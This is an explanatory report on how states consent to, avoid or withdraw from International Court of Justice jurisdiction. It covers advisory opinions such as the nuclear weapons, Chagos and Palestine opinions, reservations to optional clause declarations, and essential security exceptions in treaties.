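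Burton's *Searching for the Eastern Carelia Principle* traces the court's refusal to answer to two lines of reasoning. The League's founding treaty let the Council handle a dispute with a non-member only if that state agreed. More broadly, the judges said that no state can be forced to submit its disputes to settlement, and that answering would be "substantially equivalent to deciding the dispute between the parties". They also doubted that they could establish the facts without Russia's help.

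The judges did not make clear whether they would have refused to give an opinion if Russia had been a League member. The American judge, John Bassett Moore, favoured the broad reading, under which an opinion on a dispute always requires the consent of both sides. He later helped draft a condition for American membership of the Permanent Court, which would have barred it from considering any request concerning a dispute in which the United States had or claimed an interest. The United States never joined, but it was concerned about advisory opinions long before its dispute with Nicaragua.

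In 1950, the ICJ rejected a broad reading of the requirement that states consent to its jurisdiction. It held that no state can prevent an advisory opinion, because the opinion goes to the UN body that requested it, but that a lack of consent might still be a reason for the court to decline the request. States have repeatedly made that argument since then.

| Opinion | Who objected | Why the Court answered anyway |
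|---|---|---|
| Peace treaties (1950) | Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | The question concerned a procedure for settling disputes, not the disputes themselves |
| Western Sahara (1975) | Spain | The controversy arose in the Assembly's work on decolonization |
| Wall in occupied territory (2004) | Israel | The UN had a special responsibility for Palestine |
| Chagos (2019) | Britain | The question concerned decolonization, which was the Assembly's business |

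Each advisory opinion removed a limit that an earlier one had seemed to set. The Chagos request concerned the substance of the dispute, unlike the 1950 request. It arose from relations between two states, unlike the 1975 request, and the Assembly had taken little interest in the islands for about forty years. Crespi Reghizzi (2021) observes that the ICJ's decisions seem to contradict the view that advisory proceedings require consent.

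Burton, writing before the Chagos opinion, suggested that Eastern Carelia is best read as saying that the Court may refuse to give an opinion but need not. That fits the later cases well. But the judges have not used this power since 1923, so a state that objects has little reason to expect them to refuse.

### The nuclear weapons requests of 1996

In the early 1990s, lawyers, doctors and peace groups ran the World Court Project, a campaign to have the Court declare nuclear weapons illegal (Peace and Health Blog, *advisory opinion of the international court of justice on nuclear weapons*, 2026). They sought an advisory opinion through two UN bodies.

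In May 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) became the first to ask the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, including the WHO's constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. On 8 July 1996 the Court voted eleven to three not to answer. The United Nations' *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) explains that the WHO may prepare for the medical effects of a nuclear attack, but what it has to do for the victims does not depend on whether the attack was lawful. The opinion also explains that an agency has only the powers that states gave it, and that states gave questions of force and disarmament to the UN itself.

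Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented. He thought a health authority that would have to help after a nuclear attack had good reason to ask about the law, since prevention was part of its work. The majority's view protects governments better, because otherwise campaigners could have taken an arms question to whichever agency was most sympathetic.

The refusal made little practical difference, because the General Assembly had voted in December 1994, by 78 to 43 with 38 abstentions, to ask its own question. It asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Nonproarchive's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (2023) counts written statements from 28 states and oral statements from 22.

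The United States, Britain and France urged the judges not to answer. Opponents of the request called the question vague and abstract, warned that a reply might damage disarmament talks, and said the Court would be making law. If the Court did answer, the three Western nuclear powers wanted it to say that no general ban existed and that legality depended on the circumstances. Britain gave the example of a low-yield nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas as a use that could be legal. India, which had not yet declared itself a nuclear power, argued that any use of nuclear weapons was illegal, even in retaliation.

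Only Judge Oda voted against answering the request for an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records the votes on the substance.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorizes nuclear weapons | 14–0 |
| No rule comprehensively bans them as such | 11–3 |
| Any use must comply with the UN Charter and the laws of war | 14–0 |
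| Use would generally be unlawful, but the Court cannot decide about extreme self-defence with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, carried by the President's casting vote |
| States must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament | 14–0 |

The seven judges who opposed the fourth finding had incompatible reasons. Weeramantry, Mohamed Shahabuddeen and Abdul Koroma thought that using nuclear weapons was always unlawful, so they rejected the finding's doubt about self-defence. The American and French judges thought the majority gave too little weight to decades of deterrence. The British judge, Rosalyn Higgins, objected to leaving the central question open, and Oda did not want the Court to give an opinion at all. Ten of the fourteen judges thought that using nuclear weapons was at least generally unlawful, counting the seven in favour and the first three opponents.

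The Chinese and Russian judges voted for the finding and the American, British and French judges voted against it, so the vote does not suggest that judges simply protected nuclear powers. Twenty years later, the judges from nuclear-armed states voted together against the Marshall Islands.

The Court also addressed disarmament talks, although the request for the opinion had not raised them. It took the duty to negotiate from Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and added that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it did not say clearly whether this bound states outside the treaty. The Marshall Islands later based its claims against India and Pakistan on that finding, and the preamble of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons repeats it almost word for word. A cautious government has more reason to worry about this finding than about the tied vote, because the judges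 stated a duty without being asked and another state then tried to enforce it in a binding case.

The Court's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons did not lead any nuclear power to disarm. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. When the British government proposed replacing its nuclear submarines in 2006, it cited the opinion as rejecting the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. Campaigners cite the first half of the same finding, that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict.

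### Opinions about a particular state

The General Assembly's question that led to the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion did not name a state. Its later requests about Israel and Chagos each concerned the conduct of one government, which objected.

In 2003 the Assembly asked the Court about the barrier that Israel was building, partly inside the West Bank. Israel said the matter was a dispute to which it had not consented, and confined its written statement to that point. It said publicly that the barrier kept out suicide bombers. The Court was not convinced that security required the chosen route, and held in July 2004 that Israel must stop building in occupied territory, take down what it had built there and pay compensation. Israel kept building. In 2005 its Supreme Court said the ICJ had lacked the facts about Israel's security needs, but after its own analysis told the government to reconsider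 the route around one settlement.

Britain separated the Chagos islands from Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and later removed the inhabitants. The largest island, Diego Garcia, became an American military base. Mauritius could not sue Britain at the Court, because Britain's optional clause declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries. Law of the sea arbitrators had also declined to rule on sovereignty in 2015. When the General Assembly considered requesting an advisory opinion, British diplomats told it that the request was an attempt to get around the need for Britain's consent. In February 2019 the Court concluded by thirteen votes to one that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible.

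Britain replied that the opinion was only advisory. But in 2021 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal, in a case between Mauritius and the Maldives, treated the opinion as settling that the islands belonged to Mauritius. Britain was not a party to that case either. It opened negotiations with Mauritius in 2022, and in May 2025 signed a treaty that would hand over sovereignty but let Britain keep control of Diego Garcia for at least 99 years. Ministers defended the deal partly by warning that a binding judgment against Britain was likely. The opinion was one of several pressures on Britain, but no other advisory opinion has come as close to changing who controls a military base.

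The UN General Assembly requested the 2024 opinion at the end of 2022, as a new Israeli government took office. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu condemned the request, saying that the Jewish people are not occupiers in their own land (Cyprus Mail's *Advisory opinions do not bind states* (2023)). In July 2024 the Court held by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful and must end as rapidly as possible. It added that security concerns cannot override the ban on acquiring territory by force. The Assembly gave Israel twelve months to leave, but Israel stayed. On 1 December 2026 the Assembly again demanded an end to the occupation, by 151 votes to eight with seventeen abstentions (Anews' *UN General Assembly demands Israel end unlawful presence in Palestinian territory* (2026)).

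The Assembly's fourth request followed Israeli laws of October 2024 against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, which Israel accused of employing people who took part in Hamas's attack. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 22 October 2025* (2025) lists the arguments for refusing to answer, including that an opinion would prejudge South Africa's genocide case and that advisory proceedings were unsuitable for disputed and changing facts. The judges rejected them all, saying that the genocide case concerned different obligations and that they had enough documents to answer.

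The Court also read the question narrowly. The Assembly had asked what Israel's obligations were, so the Court did not rule on whether Israel had broken them. But it said that protecting security is not "a free-standing exception" to the laws of war, so Israel must point to a specific rule that allows it to restrict aid for security reasons. The Assembly endorsed the opinion by 139 votes to 12, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Resolution Endorsing ICJ Opinion on Israel’s Obligations, Including Cooperation with UNRWA* (2025). Israel rejected the opinion, and in January 2026 it began demolishing buildings at UNRWA's headquarters in East Jerusalem.

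### Whether opinions evade consent

Critics say that such requests are lawsuits in disguise. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative lawyers, points out that the Assembly had declared the barrier unlawful and demanded its removal before it requested the opinion. Even the United Nations University's *Referral of questions of international law to the ICJ*, a sympathetic account, explains that the request let the Assembly "reinforce its prior demands". The Court answered in 2004 that it cannot substitute its own view of an opinion's usefulness for the Assembly's.

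A General Assembly vote to request an advisory opinion does not always show that most states want one. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the requests of 1994, 2003, 2017 and 2022, because many abstained or were absent. The request about UNRWA received 137 votes, a majority of the whole membership.

Advisory opinions are not binding, and the UN Charter's rules on obeying and enforcing judgments do not cover them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Might or Right?* cites a 2001 study of six opinions that called for action by particular states. The states concerned complied with only the earliest, from 1949. That opinion confirmed that the UN could claim compensation for harm to its staff, and Israel paid for the killing of a UN mediator in Jerusalem.

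States can, however, agree to be bound by an advisory opinion. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, a dispute between the UN and a member goes to the Court for an advisory opinion that both must accept as decisive. A government that wants to keep out of court therefore also has to check its treaties for clauses like this.

The reply is correct that states need not obey advisory opinions, but it overlooks much of what governments fear. An advisory opinion can publicly find that a state broke the law, as the Nicaragua judgment did, even if that state never consented to the Court's involvement. Other judges also relied on the Chagos opinion as law. The critics therefore have a strong case about Chagos, where the Court answered the same question that Britain had kept out of binding proceedings. Their case is weaker on the occupied Palestinian territory, because the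 UN had dealt with the issue since 1947 and had to decide its own policy on it.

The risk also varies between states. *Self-Determination and Judicial Silence* (Abbas, 2026) traces the right of peoples to self-determination through the Court's opinions on Western Sahara, Chagos and Palestine. Governments that hold disputed territory are plainly exposed to requests of this kind. A government suspected of hiding a weapon has less to fear, because without its documents the judges would lack facts, a problem that helped defeat the 1923 request.

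### A possible opinion on the veto

No request about weapons or war appears to be pending in late 2026. The closest is a proposal Slovenia's president made to the Assembly in September 2025 to ask the Court what legal limits apply to a Security Council veto when genocide or crimes against humanity are at issue. EJIL: Talk! found that no other state had explicitly backed it, but considered a simple majority realistic if the question named no state or conflict. PNND, a network of parliamentarians against nuclear weapons, still calls the request "proposed" in material from a 2026 event on the thirtieth anniversary of the nuclear weapons opinion.

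EJIL: Talk! finds the Assembly's 2023 request on climate change encouraging, because it passed by consensus as a question about every state's duties. But there was no consensus on the Court's answer. In May 2026 the Assembly voted 141 to eight to support the climate opinion, with the United States and Russia among those against (The Straits Times' *UN backs world court climate opinion; US among few to oppose*). Both would have far more reason to oppose a question about their Security Council veto, but they have no veto in the Assembly and could only vote against it.

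## How states narrow or withdraw their consent

A state has a good deal of control over who may sue it and about what. It can attach reservations to its optional clause declaration, rewrite the declaration when a suit looks likely, or withdraw it. Of the 74 states that Penny examined, 58 have attached reservations. No state, however, can veto a request for an advisory opinion.

### Excluding war and national security

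India's September 2019 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Statute of the International Court of Justice*), excludes eleven kinds of dispute. One exclusion covers hostilities, armed conflict and self-defence, as the 1974 version did, but India added "measures taken for protection of national security and ensuring national defence". The new wording very probably covers India's nuclear arsenal, which the old wording may not have done. India also excluded disputes about multilateral treaties it has not joined, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

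Pakistan's 1960 declaration did not exclude disputes about wars. In March 2017, less than six months after the Court dismissed the Marshall Islands' case against it, Pakistan excluded disputes connected with "any aspect of hostilities, armed conflicts, individual or collective self-defence".

European states differ in which military disputes they exclude. In 1994 Greece excluded only "defensive military action", but since 2015 it has excluded military activities and measures for national defence or national security generally. Lithuania excludes military operations that an international security organization it belongs to has approved by consensus or unanimity. Germany's 2008 declaration excludes disputes about deploying its forces abroad and about military use of its territory, but does not mention arms exports, the subject of Nicaragua's suit.

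The Court gives effect to clear reservations. It has said it has no reason to read them restrictively and looks for what the state intended. In 1999 India shot down a Pakistani naval aircraft, and Pakistan sued. India's declaration excluded disputes with any state that "is or has been" a member of the Commonwealth, the association of mostly former British territories. The Court dismissed the case in 2000, saying it had to apply the limitation whatever India's reasons for it. Penny calculates that Canada's Commonwealth reservation alone excludes disputes with 55 states, more than a quarter of the UN's members.

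A reservation to a declaration does not, however, limit suits brought under treaties. In June 1986 Honduras excluded disputes arising from armed conflicts that might affect its territory. Nicaragua sued it seven weeks later over armed actions across their border, and the Court accepted jurisdiction under the Pact of Bogotá, to which Honduras had attached no such reservation. In 2017, six weeks after Pakistan deposited its new declaration, India sued it over Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian whom a Pakistani military court had sentenced to death for spying. India relied on a protocol to the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations that gives the Court jurisdiction, so the exclusions in Pakistan's declaration did not apply.

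### Domestic matters, other procedures and dates

Many declarations exclude matters that international law leaves to a state's domestic jurisdiction. This hinders an applicant little, because the Court decides which matters those are, and a breach of international law is by definition not a purely domestic matter. The exclusion is far more powerful if the state itself decides which matters are domestic. The United States claimed that power in the Connally reservation, and Penny counts five states that still have something similar. Malawi excludes domestic matters "as determined by the Government of Malawi", and Mexico excludes those that are domestic "in the opinion of the Mexican Government".

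The Court has avoided ruling on whether such self-judging reservations are valid. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans in the 1950s, Norway relied on France's own self-judging reservation. Neither side had challenged the clause, so the Court applied it and dismissed the case. Lauterpacht, by then a judge, thought the clause was invalid because the Statute leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the Court, and that it made the whole French declaration invalid. His reasoning would not have helped a state suing France, because without a valid declaration there is no consent.

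Another common reservation excludes disputes that the parties have agreed to settle by "some other method of peaceful settlement". Kenya relied on one when Somalia sued it in 2014 over their maritime boundary. Kenya argued that a 2009 memorandum committed the two states to negotiate instead, but the Court held that the memorandum did not rule out a judgment. Lithuania and Cambodia go further and exclude any matter that a treaty exempts from compulsory adjudication. If a weapons treaty expressly ruled out compulsory adjudication, Lithuania's reservation would prevent a suit like the one Britain faced over the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

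States also use dates to exclude old disputes from the Court's jurisdiction. Britain's 1969 declaration covered disputes arising after October 1945. The 2004 version moved the date to 1974, and the 2014 version moved it to 1984. Since 2017 the Netherlands has had a moving limit, which excludes events more than a hundred years before the suit.

### Changing the terms before a suit

A cut-off date or a new exclusion is most useful just before another state sues. In 2001 Costa Rica budgeted money for a possible suit against Nicaragua over rights on the San Juan River under an 1858 treaty and an 1888 arbitral award. That October, Nicaragua announced that in eight days it would stop accepting jurisdiction over claims based on treaties or awards from before the end of 1901.

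Costa Rica's formal objection to Nicaragua's reservation, which Verdragenbank prints in full, used Nicaragua's past arguments. Nicaragua had maintained against the United States that a state could not change its declaration at will, and against Honduras that only twelve months' notice would be reasonable. Costa Rica added that both states belonged to the Pact of Bogotá, so the reservation would not keep Nicaragua out of court. Costa Rica sued in 2005, and Nicaragua did not contest jurisdiction.

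Britain had expressly reserved the right to change its exclusions with immediate effect. In 2004, Mauritius threatened to leave the Commonwealth so that it could sue over the Chagos islands. Britain promptly extended its exclusion of disputes with Commonwealth members to cover former members. In December 2014, eight months after the Marshall Islands sued, Britain also excluded any dispute substantially the same as one already submitted to the Court. The judges later held that there had been no dispute between the Marshall Islands and Britain, so it is unclear whether the 2014 exclusion would have stopped a second application.

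The Court has accepted such manoeuvres when the declaration allows them. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, it suggested that reasonable notice was needed to withdraw declarations with no withdrawal terms, and in 2016 it said that a state is free to provide for immediate withdrawal. Lawyers still disagree about whether "immediate" can mean without notice. Penny argues that it can, which fits the Court's words better.

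### Iran's declaration against Canada

A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction just before it sues. Portugal accepted the optional clause in December 1955 and sued India three days later over access to Portuguese enclaves there. India complained of the surprise, but the Court ruled that states that have accepted the clause must expect to be sued by new members on the day they join. Many governments responded by barring suits from states that accepted the clause less than twelve months earlier, or only for the dispute in question. Nigeria had no such bar when Cameroon accepted the clause and sued it in March 1994, but added one in 1998.

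Canada had no such bar either. On 26 June 2023 Iran deposited its first declaration since 1951, and the next day it sued Canada. Canadian law removes the usual immunity from lawsuits for foreign states that the government has listed as supporters of terrorism, so victims can sue Iran in Canadian courts and claim its property there. Iran said this violated its immunity under international law.

In its declaration, Iran accepts the Court's jurisdiction over only two subjects: the immunity of states and their property from lawsuits, and the immunity of that property from seizure. It specifically excludes disputes about territory and disputes with states that it does not recognize. Iran can therefore sue over immunity without risking a suit over its nuclear programme or armed forces. It can also amend or withdraw the declaration with immediate effect.

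Iran's declaration accepts the Court's jurisdiction only over the kinds of dispute it lists. Equatorial Guinea made a similar declaration in 2017, covering the immunities of states and senior officials. Some scholars doubt that such declarations are valid, because Article 36(2) refers to accepting jurisdiction in "all legal disputes". The Court's earlier decisions suggest that it will accept Iran's. States may exclude almost anything by reservation, so it would be odd if they could not reach the same result by listing what they accept.

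### How six months' notice can close the door

Canada replaced its own declaration on 28 August 2023, two months after Iran sued it. It adopted the twelve-month bar and a second condition, copied almost word for word from Britain's 2017 declaration. A state must now notify Canada in writing of its claim, and of its intention to go to the Court if they cannot settle, at least six months before filing.

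Penny argues that this makes Canada's acceptance compulsory in name only, because Canada also keeps the right to change or end its declaration with immediate effect. Suppose Bremia wants to sue Canada over a military operation:

1. Bremia sends the notice, which tells Canada exactly what the claim is about.
2. It has to wait six months.
3. At any time in those months, Canada can exclude disputes with Bremia, or disputes about military operations, or withdraw altogether.
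4. When Bremia files, the Court has no jurisdiction.

Neither the right to withdraw at once nor a notice requirement is enough alone to let a state escape a suit. Canada had long been able to withdraw at once, but Iran gave it no warning before suing. Poland adopted the notice requirement in 2024, but changes to its declaration take effect only after six months, so it would have to act on almost the same day that the notice arrived.

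| State | Notice requirement since | When a change to its declaration takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | February 2017 | At once |
| Latvia | September 2019 | At once |
| Canada | August 2023 | At once |
| Poland | July 2024 (effective January 2025) | After six months |
| Germany | October 2025 | At once |

Governments defend the requirement as a chance to negotiate. Sir Alan Duncan, the British minister who announced it, cited the Court's reasoning in the Marshall Islands case. A Canadian official told a Senate committee in 2024 that the six-month period would encourage states to talk first. Penny replies that the threat of a judgment pushes both sides to compromise during talks, and that this threat disappears if the respondent can cancel it.

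The legal argument is strong, although no state has yet used the six months to escape a suit and the Court has never ruled on such a clause. A judge could hold that a power to refuse each case is incompatible with accepting compulsory jurisdiction. Even then, the whole declaration would most likely be void, and the respondent would still escape. The real restraint is political, because Canada would have to block a named state's claim in public, which would suggest that it expected to lose. Penny thinks Canada would do better to withdraw its declaration altogether.

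Canada's condition also limits its own suits, because reciprocity probably requires it to give six months' notice before suing another state, as Britain has accepted for itself. Many potential respondents could use that time to withdraw, though not those that have promised six months' notice of withdrawal. Spain addresses this imbalance by promising six months' notice of withdrawal, but only a shorter period towards states that have promised less.

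The waiting period matters in disputes about wars even if Canada never changes its declaration. An applicant in the middle of a conflict wants an interim order within weeks. If it files without first giving notice, its claim falls outside Canada's consent, and the Court has no apparent jurisdiction on which to base an order.

Britain's 2017 declaration also excludes any claim connected with nuclear weapons or disarmament unless China, France, Russia and the United States have consented to the Court's jurisdiction and are parties to the case. None of the four accepts the optional clause, so in practice the exclusion is complete. Britain thereby wrote into its consent an argument the Court never decided, that the judges could not assess Britain's conduct without the other nuclear powers.

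### Withdrawals and what came before them

Some states have withdrawn their consent instead of adding exclusions. The United Nations records when they ended their declarations. The best-known withdrawals from treaties are further examples.

| Year | Exit | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Iran ends its declaration | Britain sues over the nationalization of its oil company |
| 1967 | South Africa ends its declaration | The Court dismisses the South West Africa case |
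| 1974 | France ends its declaration | Interim order against nuclear tests in the Pacific |
| 1985 | United States ends its declaration | Nicaragua's suit |
| 1985 | Israel ends its declaration | The American withdrawal six weeks earlier |
| 2001 | Colombia ends its declaration | Nicaragua prepares to sue, and files the next day |
| 2005 | United States leaves the consular protocol | Judgment for Mexico over prisoners on death row |
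| 2012 | Colombia leaves the Pact of Bogotá | Judgment giving Nicaragua a large area of sea |
| 2018 | United States ends its 1955 treaty with Iran | Interim order about sanctions on Iran |
| 2018 | United States leaves the diplomatic protocol | Palestine sues over the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem |
| 2021 | Kenya ends its declaration | Somalia's boundary case nears judgment |

France first tried a reservation in its 1966 declaration, which excluded activities connected with national defence. In June 1973 the Court still ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that spread radioactive fallout on Australia and New Zealand. Both countries had also invoked a 1928 settlement treaty, which was enough for an interim order. According to Penny, France withdrew instead of writing tighter exclusions partly because an applicant could still ask for interim orders under any declaration, however narrow.

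The Court settled in 1953 that a pending case continues even if a state's consent ends. Guatemala's declaration had expired a few weeks after Liechtenstein sued. Kenya withdrew its consent on 24 September 2021, and eighteen days later the Court fixed its maritime boundary with Somalia. Iran's suit over sanctions also continued after the 1955 treaty ended, and in 2021 the Court held that it had jurisdiction.

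Leaving a treaty can prompt another state to sue sooner. Colombia's exit from the Pact of Bogotá took effect only after a year. Nicaragua filed two more cases during that year, the second on the last full day before the exit took effect, and the Court ruled in 2016 that it could hear both. Colombia later won one of them and lost most of the other. Colombia had earlier withdrawn from the optional clause, a day before Nicaragua's first suit, but this achieved little because the Pact still bound it.

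The consular and diplomatic protocols were much easier to leave than most treaties with a court clause, because they do almost nothing except give the Court jurisdiction. The United States could leave them and keep all its rights under the two conventions they supplement. Commentators who want Israel to withdraw from compromissory clauses face a harder problem with the Genocide Convention. Its clause is part of the treaty and Israel can no longer add a reservation, so Israel would have to leave the whole convention. The convention renews every five years for parties that have not given six months' notice, and the current period ends in January 2031. South Africa's case would continue even if Israel withdrew, and Israel would be renouncing a treaty against genocide while denying that it had committed genocide.

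### Whether losing makes states leave

Only two of the eleven exits, by the United States in 2005 and Colombia in 2012, followed a final judgment against the state that left. South Africa had won its case, and nobody had sued Israel. The others left at an earlier stage, because of an interim order, a ruling on jurisdiction or the suit itself. Governments seem to leave because they have to answer for something they consider vital, whether or not they eventually lose.

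Exits are also rare. Ten of the eleven came before December 2019, by which time states had filed 111 suits based on advance consent, according to Vermeer and Akande. The table probably misses a few exits, but even so there was only about one for every eleven suits, and the United States and Colombia account for more than half of the exits. Many states that lose a case do not withdraw their consent. Uganda still has the declaration it made in 1963, although the Court held in 2005 that it had unlawfully invaded the Congo and in 2022 ordered it to pay $325 million.

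The American withdrawal of 1985 did not lead to widespread withdrawals either. At most 52 states, fewer than a third of the UN's 159 members, had declarations then, compared with 75 states today. According to the texts in Verdragenbank, at least twenty states that had no declaration in October 1985 have since made one, including Cyprus, Hungary, Cameroon, Germany and Ireland. Over the same period Israel, Colombia and Kenya withdrew theirs, and El Salvador and Nauru let theirs expire. The Court also became busier. Vermeer and Akande count 62 cases in its first 45 years, 35 in the 1990s and 53 from 2001 to late 2019.

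These totals are less informative about security disputes, because Germany, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Djibouti and Romania all accepted compulsory jurisdiction after 1985 but excluded some or all military disputes. Growth has also slowed, with Equatorial Guinea and Iran the only newcomers in the decade before Penny wrote. Iceland's declaration is a welcome exception, with no military exclusion, notice requirement or twelve-month bar.

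Lawsuits have a clearer effect on the terms of consent than on the number of states that give it. Nigeria, Japan, Britain, Pakistan, India, Canada and Germany kept their declarations after another state sued them, but later tightened their terms. After losing a whaling case to Australia in 2014, Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea the following year. Some of these changes may have had other causes, and Germany's came twenty months after Nicaragua's application. But these seven changes are better evidence that lawsuits make states cautious than the few withdrawals are. Neither count includes the governments that watched these cases and never accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

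## Essential security exceptions

When one state sues another under a treaty, any protection for the respondent's security decisions must come from that treaty. Many treaties on trade, investment, extradition and legal assistance contain an essential security exception, which allows a state to take measures it needs to protect its essential security interests. The United States has invoked such exceptions in four cases at the Court, and the judges have not yet accepted one as a defence. France succeeded with a differently worded exception.

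### Whether the exception stops the case

A security exception can remove a dispute from the Court's jurisdiction and so end the case at the preliminary objections stage. Alternatively, it may be only a defence on the merits. The Court then hears the whole case and, if the exception applies, finds that the state did not breach the treaty.

The 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua says that it "shall not preclude" measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case, the International Court of Justice gave two reasons why this exception did not remove its jurisdiction. First, the exception is an article of the treaty, so a dispute about its meaning is a dispute about interpreting the treaty, which the compromissory clause sends to the Court. Second, the exception does not use the wording of the 1947 General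 Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers action that a state "considers necessary".

The 1955 Treaty of Amity between the United States and Iran has an almost identical exception, and in 1996 the Court said that it also gave the parties only "a possible defence on the merits". In a case about frozen Iranian assets, the United States still argued that national security put the matter outside the Court's jurisdiction, but the judges unanimously rejected the argument in 2019, according to Courthouse News. In a later case about sanctions, the United States conceded that the exception did not affect jurisdiction but asked the judges to decide on it first, because it would dispose of all Iran's claims. The International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2021) rejects this request too, because judges cannot tell whether a measure was necessary without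 examining the facts. Even Charles Brower, whom the United States had chosen to sit in the case, agreed about the essential security clause.

A state that relies on a security exception may have to justify its security policy to judges for years, even if its defence is good. Iran filed the Certain Iranian Assets case in June 2016, and the Court did not rule on the security defence until March 2023.

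Governments can exclude security disputes from a court's jurisdiction if the treaty says so clearly, but judges still decide which disputes the exclusion covers. The UN law of the sea convention lets a state refuse compulsory procedures for "disputes concerning military activities", and Russia and Ukraine had both done so. Ukraine nevertheless sued after Russia seized three of its naval vessels near the Kerch Strait in 2018. The law of the sea tribunal ordered Russia to release them because it provisionally considered the seizure more like law enforcement than a military operation. Arbitrators later found that part of the incident was military.

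### How judges test what is "necessary"

In the Nicaragua case, the Court asked whether the risk to American security was reasonable and whether the measures were necessary, "not merely useful". It accepted that essential security interests go beyond defence against an armed attack. But it held that the mining of Nicaraguan harbours and the attacks on ports "cannot possibly be justified" as necessary.

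The legality of the trade embargo was harder to decide. On 1 May 1985 President Reagan declared Nicaragua's policies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American national security and banned trade with the country. The judges noted that Nicaragua's policies, and American criticism of them, had been consistent for the previous four years. They had no evidence of how those policies had become a threat in May 1985, so they held that the embargo broke the treaty.

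For a government worried about its freedom of action, the ruling on the embargo is more troubling than the ruling on the mines. An embargo uses no force, and governments generally regard the choice of trading partners as their own. However, the United States had left the case by then and did not explain the embargo to the judges, who might have accepted it if given reasons.

The Oil Platforms case arose from the Iran-Iraq War. In 1987 American warships began escorting Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On 16 October a missile hit one of these tankers near Kuwait, and three days later the US Navy attacked two Iranian offshore oil complexes. In April 1988, after an American warship struck a mine, the Navy attacked two more complexes. Iran sued the United States in 1992 under their Treaty of Amity, which promises "freedom of commerce and navigation" between the two countries'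 territories.

The United States argued that the treaty's security exception was wider than the right of self-defence, and that the judges should test the attacks only against the exception. In 2003 the Court held instead that armed force counts as "necessary" under the exception only if it meets the conditions for lawful self-defence. The United States had not proved that Iran had made an armed attack on it, so the exception did not apply.

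Iran still lost because the attacks had not interrupted commerce between the two countries. The platforms that the Navy attacked in 1987 were under repair and not producing oil, and an American embargo had stopped direct oil trade before the April 1988 attacks.

### Judging the use of force through a commercial treaty

The United States won a case in which the Court had found its use of force unjustified. *Oil's Well that Ends Well* (2004) notes that very many of the judges harshly criticized the judgment in their own opinions.

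*Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans* states that the only issue was whether the United States had violated the article on commerce, not whether it had acted in self-defence. It calls the finding on the exception an *obiter dictum*, a remark that the decision did not need. *Separate Opinion of Judge Buergenthal*, by the Court's American judge, points out that an exception matters only when there is a breach to excuse. The Court had justified considering the exception first partly by citing a statement by the United States that the judges could choose the order. *Separate Opinion of Judge Higgins* objects that this took the statement out of context, because the United States had also said that the Court need not consider the exception if it found no breach.

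Critics object that the Court went beyond what Iran and the United States had consented to. The two governments had agreed to let it settle disputes about a commercial treaty, and by the time Iran sued, the United States no longer accepted the optional clause. Fontanelli quotes a description of compromissory clauses as having a "compartmentalizing effect", meaning that they confine the Court to disputes under the treaty that contains them.

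The International Court of Justice's press release *Oil Platforms* (2003) reports a vote of fourteen to two for the finding that the essential security exception did not justify the United States' attacks on Iranian oil platforms. This overstates support for the finding, because the same vote also rejected Iran's claim. Judges Kooijmans, Buergenthal and Higgins voted with the majority even though they objected to including the finding in the judgment, while the two judges who voted against thought Iran should have won.

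The majority defended its approach in the judgment, which the case-law database WorldCourts reproduces. Neither government mentioned the Treaty of Amity when the attacks took place, and the United States told the Security Council, and later the Court, that it was acting in self-defence. The treaty also begins by promising "firm and enduring peace and sincere friendship", which is hard to reconcile with an exception that allows unlawful force. Finally, under the general rules for interpreting treaties, judges must take account of other international law that binds the parties. Von Carlowitz, in *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively*, welcomes the judgment as a statement of the limits on the use of force.

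This is a good defence of how the majority read the exception. If a treaty excuses "necessary" measures, judges need a standard of necessity, and the law of self-defence is the obvious one for an attack by warships. But it doesn't explain why the majority had to rule on the exception when Iran's claim failed regardless, and the critics are right about that. The outcome should also worry anyone drafting a treaty, because a clause meant to protect security decisions gave the Court its reason to examine them. Without the clause, the judges could have disposed of Iran's claim by looking only at trade.

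### When the state judges for itself

The Court's main ruling on a self-judging treaty clause concerned a criminal investigation. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, died in unexplained circumstances in Djibouti in 1995. In 2004 Djibouti invoked a 1986 treaty on legal assistance to ask France for the file on his death. The treaty let a state refuse a request if it "considers" that complying is likely to harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. France refused, and Djibouti sued.

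In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the Court held that the security clause gave France "a very considerable discretion" to refuse to share a file, but that France had to use it in good faith. The Court therefore examined the French investigating judge's explanation that the file contained intelligence documents, and accepted that this reason fell within the clause. It did not decide whether sharing the file would have harmed French security. France lost on a smaller point because it had not given Djibouti the reasons for refusal that the treaty required.

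An honest government that records its reasons should be able to pass this test. A government that refused solely to save an official from embarrassment should fail, but the applicant would have to prove that motive, which is difficult when the respondent holds the documents.

In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel applied a somewhat stricter test under GATT's "considers necessary" clause. It upheld Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit, but first checked for itself that there was an emergency in international relations, which the clause requires.

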